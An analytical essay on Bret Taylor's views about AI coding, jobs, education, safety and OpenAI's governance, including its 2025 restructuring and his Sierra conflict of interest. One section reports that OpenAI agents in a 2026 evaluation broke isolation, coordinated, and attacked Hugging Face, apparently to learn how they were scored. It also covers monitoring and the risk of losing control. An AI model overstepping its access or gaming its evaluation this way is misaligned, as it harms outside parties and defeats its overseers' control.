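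Brian Yang told a conference in November that an OpenAI team had built ChatGPT's advertising product with Codex agents and no human-written code, according to InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026). The title of his talk gave the development time as six weeks. Yang described engineers as managers of agents. Taylor had similarly predicted in his 2024 essay that they would become operators of a "code generating machine".

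Use is also spreading beyond OpenAI. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, fastest among people other than software developers, its original audience. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who requested at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose almost tenfold.

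These figures come from OpenAI's employees and paid contractors, and they measure use more than results. A user can request a day's work and get something useless. Johnston and colleagues also report that the median OpenAI researcher generated over 50 times as much text and code in June 2026 as in November 2025, but Taylor has argued, in defence of charging by outcome, that the amount a model produces is a poor guide to its value.

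Many old practices have become more important, which counts against the two-year forecast. Yang's team relied on layers of tests, sandboxes and reviews of proposed changes. Yang also warned about low-quality "slop" and unsafe actions by agents, and advised other companies to adopt the method gradually. Taylor explained on Cheeky Pint that such practices help because a software project already contains error messages, tests, past reviews and a history of every change, which an agent can use to check whether it is doing well. Agents also make good use of grep, a text-search tool from the 1970s.

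With four months left, the forecast looks about right for the daily work of programmers at the most advanced companies, but too strong for "most" practices. It looks even less accurate for companies that have barely started.

The five-year forecast is harder to believe if taken literally, because companies keep working software for decades. Faster coding could make the forecast either more or less likely to come true. Sottiaux said redesigning a large system once took years and now takes far less time, which makes old code easier to replace. But he also said agents can update a whole codebase's outside components within hours, so old code is easier to maintain too. Taylor's practical point, that Sierra should value its culture above its current technology, doesn't depend on the date. He has since suggested that a record of what a program is for may outlast the code.

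He also predicted on Cheeky Pint that an AI discovery would reach the mainstream press in 2026, though he said he wasn't confident. He wanted something easier to grasp than the proofs AI had produced so far, and he hoped it would inspire people. The Riemann hypothesis brought the publicity, but many in the industry found it more frightening than inspiring.

### Jobs and education

Taylor advises people not to define themselves by their tools. He told Latent Space that a programmer's job was never to type, just as an earlier generation's job was never to punch holes in cards. The lasting part of the job is judgment about what to build, and he pointed out that start-ups sometimes beat Google with far fewer engineers because they make better decisions. He urged programmers to try each new tool and not be "the last accountant to embrace Excel".

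In August 2025, Taylor said AI was "obviating" his identity as a programmer and predicted a hard transition for those affected, but he also compared AI to an "Iron Man suit" for workers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI’s chairman says ChatGPT is ‘obviating’ his own job*). He expects generalists to do well, especially those who understand customers, have good taste and know enough engineering to direct agents. Collison said he had seen the same at Stripe.

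On Cheeky Pint, Taylor said it was wrong to think of AI as replacing people, and that companies should apply it to whole processes. If approving a new supplier takes 17 days, giving the lawyers a faster way to edit contracts may help very little, because the request also waits for finance, purchasing and IT. One person responsible for the entire process might cut it to a day. He thinks this is why AI has raised productivity less outside software, and that the gains will come as vendors build agents for such processes.

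This is a plausible account of slow adoption, but it is less reassuring about jobs than it sounds. A company that automates most of a process may need fewer people to run it, and Sierra assumes in its case for outcome-based pricing that its clients will need fewer call-centre employees. Collison mentioned that the payments company Block had just announced it would cut almost half its staff because of AI, but Taylor didn't address the example.

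Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a strong counterargument about programmers in their June 2026 essay, "Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't", which Willison (2026) summarised. They chose software because it is unusually exposed to AI, so if engineers keep their jobs, people in many other professions probably have more time than the boldest forecasts predict.

Taylor's advice on education follows from his advice on work. Farnam Street paraphrases him as saying schools should teach pupils how to learn and think, through writing, mathematics and science, because particular tools soon go out of date. Sottiaux's experience supports this, since he said the people who do well at OpenAI can quickly make sense of an unfamiliar system.

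Taylor also expects AI to give every child the kind of tutor that only wealthy families could afford. He described using ChatGPT to help his daughter understand Shakespeare, and suggested that AI could teach the same history course through podcasts for auditory learners, flashcards for those who need repetition and pictures for visual learners. His point about learning styles is weak, because psychologists have found little evidence that matching lessons to a pupil's preferred style improves results. A better reason to use AI as a tutor is that it will answer any number of questions, but pupils can also have it write their Shakespeare essays without reading the play.

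## What did he say about AI safety and regulation, and how has OpenAI's board acted since?

Taylor and Parrish began discussing safety about 47 minutes into the episode. In *#224 Bret Taylor*, Parrish divides the discussion into four chapters: AI that improves itself, safety measures and supervision, benefiting humanity, and regulation and geopolitics. Farnam Street's single takeaway from all four is that Western democracies "must lead in AI development" so that AGI benefits humanity, while balancing safety against competition between states.

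Farnam Street also lists three engineering disasters among the episode's references, without explaining how they came up. The Quebec Bridge collapsed during construction in 1907, wind tore apart the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in 1940, and a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant partly melted down in 1979. They could support different lessons, since engineers learned from the bridge collapses and kept building, while many people blame the reaction to Three Mile Island for holding back nuclear power.

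Taylor's other interviews give a fuller picture of his views.

### Safety and OpenAI's mission

In Masters of Scale's *Your business can’t wait until AI is perfect*, Hoffman asked Taylor in 2024 about OpenAI's safety and security committee, which oversaw decisions about the safety of OpenAI's models and then included both directors and managers. Taylor called safety "a hugely important part" of the mission and a geopolitical issue as well as a technical one. He said he would be disappointed if the committee didn't evolve as the models advanced. In September 2024 OpenAI turned it into a committee of outside directors under Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and Altman and Taylor both left.

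Taylor described the committee as part of "responsible iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing more capable models in stages and learning from how people use each one. This works if the early failures are small enough to correct, as when a chatbot makes up a fact. Taylor thought even that failure might have a benefit, since people who know that chatbots invent things may check more of what they read online. The method offers less protection against a model whose first serious failure does great harm, or one that fails inside the developer's own systems before release.

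In February 2025 he told Latent Space that many of the board's discussions were about research and its implications for humanity, "which is primarily safety". He also thought the free version of ChatGPT served the mission, because AGI can't benefit all of humanity if most people can't afford it. He said OpenAI had the best AGI safety team in the world, which is hard to reconcile with Jan Leike's resignation nine months earlier. Leike had jointly led OpenAI's team on controlling superhuman AI, and when he resigned he complained that safety had taken second place to products.

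Taylor noted that AI developers have good reason to work on coding agents, because much of the work of building AGI is writing code. A model that writes code well can help build a better model, which can then help even more. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, is alarmed by this loop. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had predicted it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. His own estimate was several months to several years. He saw a meaningful risk that the resulting acceleration would soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control.

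### The argument that democracies must lead

Farnam Street's takeaway rests on an argument that is common in American debates about AI. Its proponents usually say that AGI would bring great economic and military power, and that Chinese companies would carry on developing it if American companies stopped. They expect the country in the lead to have the most influence over how people use the technology and what rules apply to it. They argue that a democracy is less likely to abuse that position because voters, courts and a free press can restrain its government. They conclude that safety rules have a drawback if they slow the West more than its rivals.

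The main objection is that both governments can reason this way, which gives each a motive to cut corners on safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made this point to Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He expects competition between the United States and China to override normal safety considerations. He also thinks it quite plausible that China would steal a leading American company's model. The United States would then have taken the risks of hurrying and kept little of its lead.

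Supporters of the argument can reply that a country needs a lead to be careful. A developer a year ahead can spend six months on safety and still be in front, while one that has fallen behind has little influence. But the leader has to be willing to use its lead for safety work. In the good ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo helped write, developers pause at the last minute to make sure their systems will do what people intend. Kokotajlo still calls this a "terrifying path" because so much depends on a few companies' restraint.

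OpenAI's closest competitors include Anthropic and Google, which are also American, so a wish to keep democracies ahead of China doesn't justify hurrying to beat them. If these companies are only months apart, none is far enough ahead to slow down much for the sake of caution.

Sebastian Mallaby describes a wider version of the problem in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*. American policymakers want to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and sustain innovation, and he argues that these goals partly conflict. Taylor, at least in Farnam Street's paraphrase, recognises the conflict but doesn't say how much safety he would give up to stay ahead.

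According to an unofficial digest of the Farnam Street episode, he said a country that wants to be an AI superpower should start with computing power, which means electricity, land and capital for data centres. Research laboratories and talent would follow, he said. This advice avoids the conflict because a government can act on it without relaxing any safety rule. It also suits OpenAI, which needs enormous amounts of computing power.

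On regulation, Taylor told Hoffman that he had "so much empathy for regulators" but thought the best way to hold large technology companies accountable was to help start-ups compete with them. He was talking about the technology industry in general, and the idea fits frontier AI badly. Only a few companies can afford to build foundation models, as he told Parrish, so a start-up can't easily replace a careless one. Competition also does nothing for people harmed by an AI system they never chose to use. Taylor acknowledged something similar when he told Hoffman that each AI company's actions affect everybody else. He named job losses as the industry's other public trust problem, and said Sierra had set aside some of its equity for retraining and related work.

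### What he thinks a board is for

Taylor and Parrish discussed the role of a board starting at 14:14 in the episode. The unofficial digest includes one piece of advice, apparently from this part, that leaders should serve on boards to see how another company works and learn to be useful without running it.

Taylor said on Cheeky Pint in March 2026 that OpenAI's board was the first nonprofit board he had served on. He found it clarifying that "your sole duty is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity", and said this made him think about decisions very differently.

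Taylor has dealt with Elon Musk under both kinds of duty. He chaired Twitter's board when Musk bought the company in 2022, and the directors' job was to get shareholders the price Musk had agreed to pay. In February 2025 Musk led a $97.4 billion bid for control of OpenAI, and Meyer (2025), in *Bret Taylor faced off against Elon Musk in the Twitter takeover drama*, pointed out that Taylor had to face him again. OpenAI's directors could refuse for the sake of the mission, and they did so unanimously. Taylor told Collison that he hadn't enjoyed the conflict at Twitter and would have felt the same whoever had won.

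A duty to humanity is also harder to enforce than a duty to shareholders. Shareholders can compare an offer with the share price, but nobody has an agreed measure of benefit to humanity. Directors can defend almost any decision as serving the mission, whether they release a model early so more people can use it or hold it back for more testing.

The choice of directors therefore matters a lot. After the November 2023 crisis the board had only three members, and Taylor told Collison that they had to build the rest almost from scratch. They asked who would represent the nonprofit, safety and the economic effects of AI, and who understood how very large infrastructure projects are financed.

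### The restructuring of October 2025

On 5 May 2025, three weeks after Parrish released the episode, Taylor announced that OpenAI's board had dropped a plan for the nonprofit to give up control of the business. This was the board's largest decision since the episode. The directors had consulted the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had the power to challenge the plan.

OpenAI completed a revised restructuring on 28 October. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the business. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.

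The foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, also obtained two important conditions. On questions of safety or security, the company's directors may consider only the mission. The safety committee remains part of the nonprofit and can stop a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

Critics, including the consumer group Public Citizen, doubted that the nonprofit would really control the company. One reason for doubt is that many of the same people sit on both boards. Taylor chairs both, and Dina reported that the two bank chief executives appointed in July 2026, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined both. If the nonprofit concluded that the company was neglecting its mission, several of its directors would have to overrule a company board on which they also sit.

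The overlap also has an advantage. Toner complained that, under the old arrangement, the nonprofit's directors didn't know what the business was doing, and directors who sit on both boards are much more likely to know. But Taylor's description of his "sole duty" now fits only his work for the foundation. As a director of the company, he must also consider its shareholders, except on safety and security.

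Shareholders may soon have more influence at OpenAI, which Dina reported was considering a stock market listing as early as 2027. Dina interpreted the choice of two bankers as preparation for a listing. Taylor explained the choice by saying their experience would matter as OpenAI served "more businesses and people around the world".

Christiano, who used to lead research at OpenAI on making AI systems do what people intend, joined both the nonprofit's board and the safety committee. His appointment partly answers Rosie Campbell's worry about the new directors' safety experience. Christiano wrote that the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, but he joined because he believed OpenAI could still make a large difference.

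The board deserves credit for appointing someone who would publish such a view. Christiano called his decision neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and asked people to judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. By that standard, a decision by the committee to delay a profitable model would count for more than any appointment.

### The Hugging Face break-in

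In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The independent evaluator METR (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

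The incident challenges what Taylor told Hoffman in 2024: "Technology is neither good or bad. It's how it's used." That view is sensible for a tool that does what its user wants, but here the agents found their own way to pursue a goal, and the victim was a company outside the test.

It also exposed a limit of the safety committee's best-known power. The committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, but these agents did their damage during testing. To prevent a repeat, the directors would also have to supervise how OpenAI uses its models internally.

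OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). By then, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), OpenAI had extended its monitoring to every evaluation of its most capable models and every run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. But the UK AI Security Institute reported in December that frontier models were becoming harder to monitor, so OpenAI may need other safeguards.

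The company took these measures, and they show little about what Taylor or the other directors did. A court may have to examine whether the safeguards were adequate, which is close to what the safety committee is meant to examine.

### Taylor's conflict of interest

Taylor's two jobs overlap because Sierra buys models from OpenAI and both companies sell AI to businesses. When he launched Sierra in February 2024, he said in an interview that his work at OpenAI was governance, not day-to-day operations (Robison, 2024, *OpenAI Chair Bret Taylor says he’ll recuse himself*). He said Sierra also used other suppliers and was making a product for companies, not trying to build AGI. He didn't think the two competed directly, but said he would withdraw from decisions "whenever there is a potential for overlap".

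Hoffman had been stricter about conflicts of interest. Robison noted that he left OpenAI's board in 2023 to avoid the appearance of a conflict with other AI start-ups he was involved in.

Taylor's rule works well for a decision that plainly involves Sierra, such as a contract between the two companies, because he can leave the room while the other directors vote. It works less well for broad questions of strategy. If OpenAI cuts the price of its models, Sierra's costs fall. If OpenAI decides to sell its own customer-service agents, Sierra gains a powerful competitor. If OpenAI delays a model for safety testing, Sierra may have to wait for an improvement it could sell to clients. Taylor would miss much of the board's work if he withdrew from all such discussions, but if he stayed, he would be voting on matters that affect his own company.

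The overlap between Sierra and OpenAI has probably grown since 2024, when Taylor described Sierra as working at "a slightly higher altitude" than OpenAI. When he welcomed the two bankers, he emphasised OpenAI's growing business with companies. Sierra has also become far more valuable. If Taylor still has no equity in OpenAI, his financial interest lies with Sierra, OpenAI's customer and possible competitor.

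A director who withdraws from a vote also still knows what he has learned on the board. Taylor told Latent Space that the board sometimes hears about new research "super early", and that hearing researchers discuss the future is his favourite part of every meeting. Even if he keeps OpenAI's secrets, knowing early what models will soon be able to do would help anyone decide what an AI-agent company should build next.
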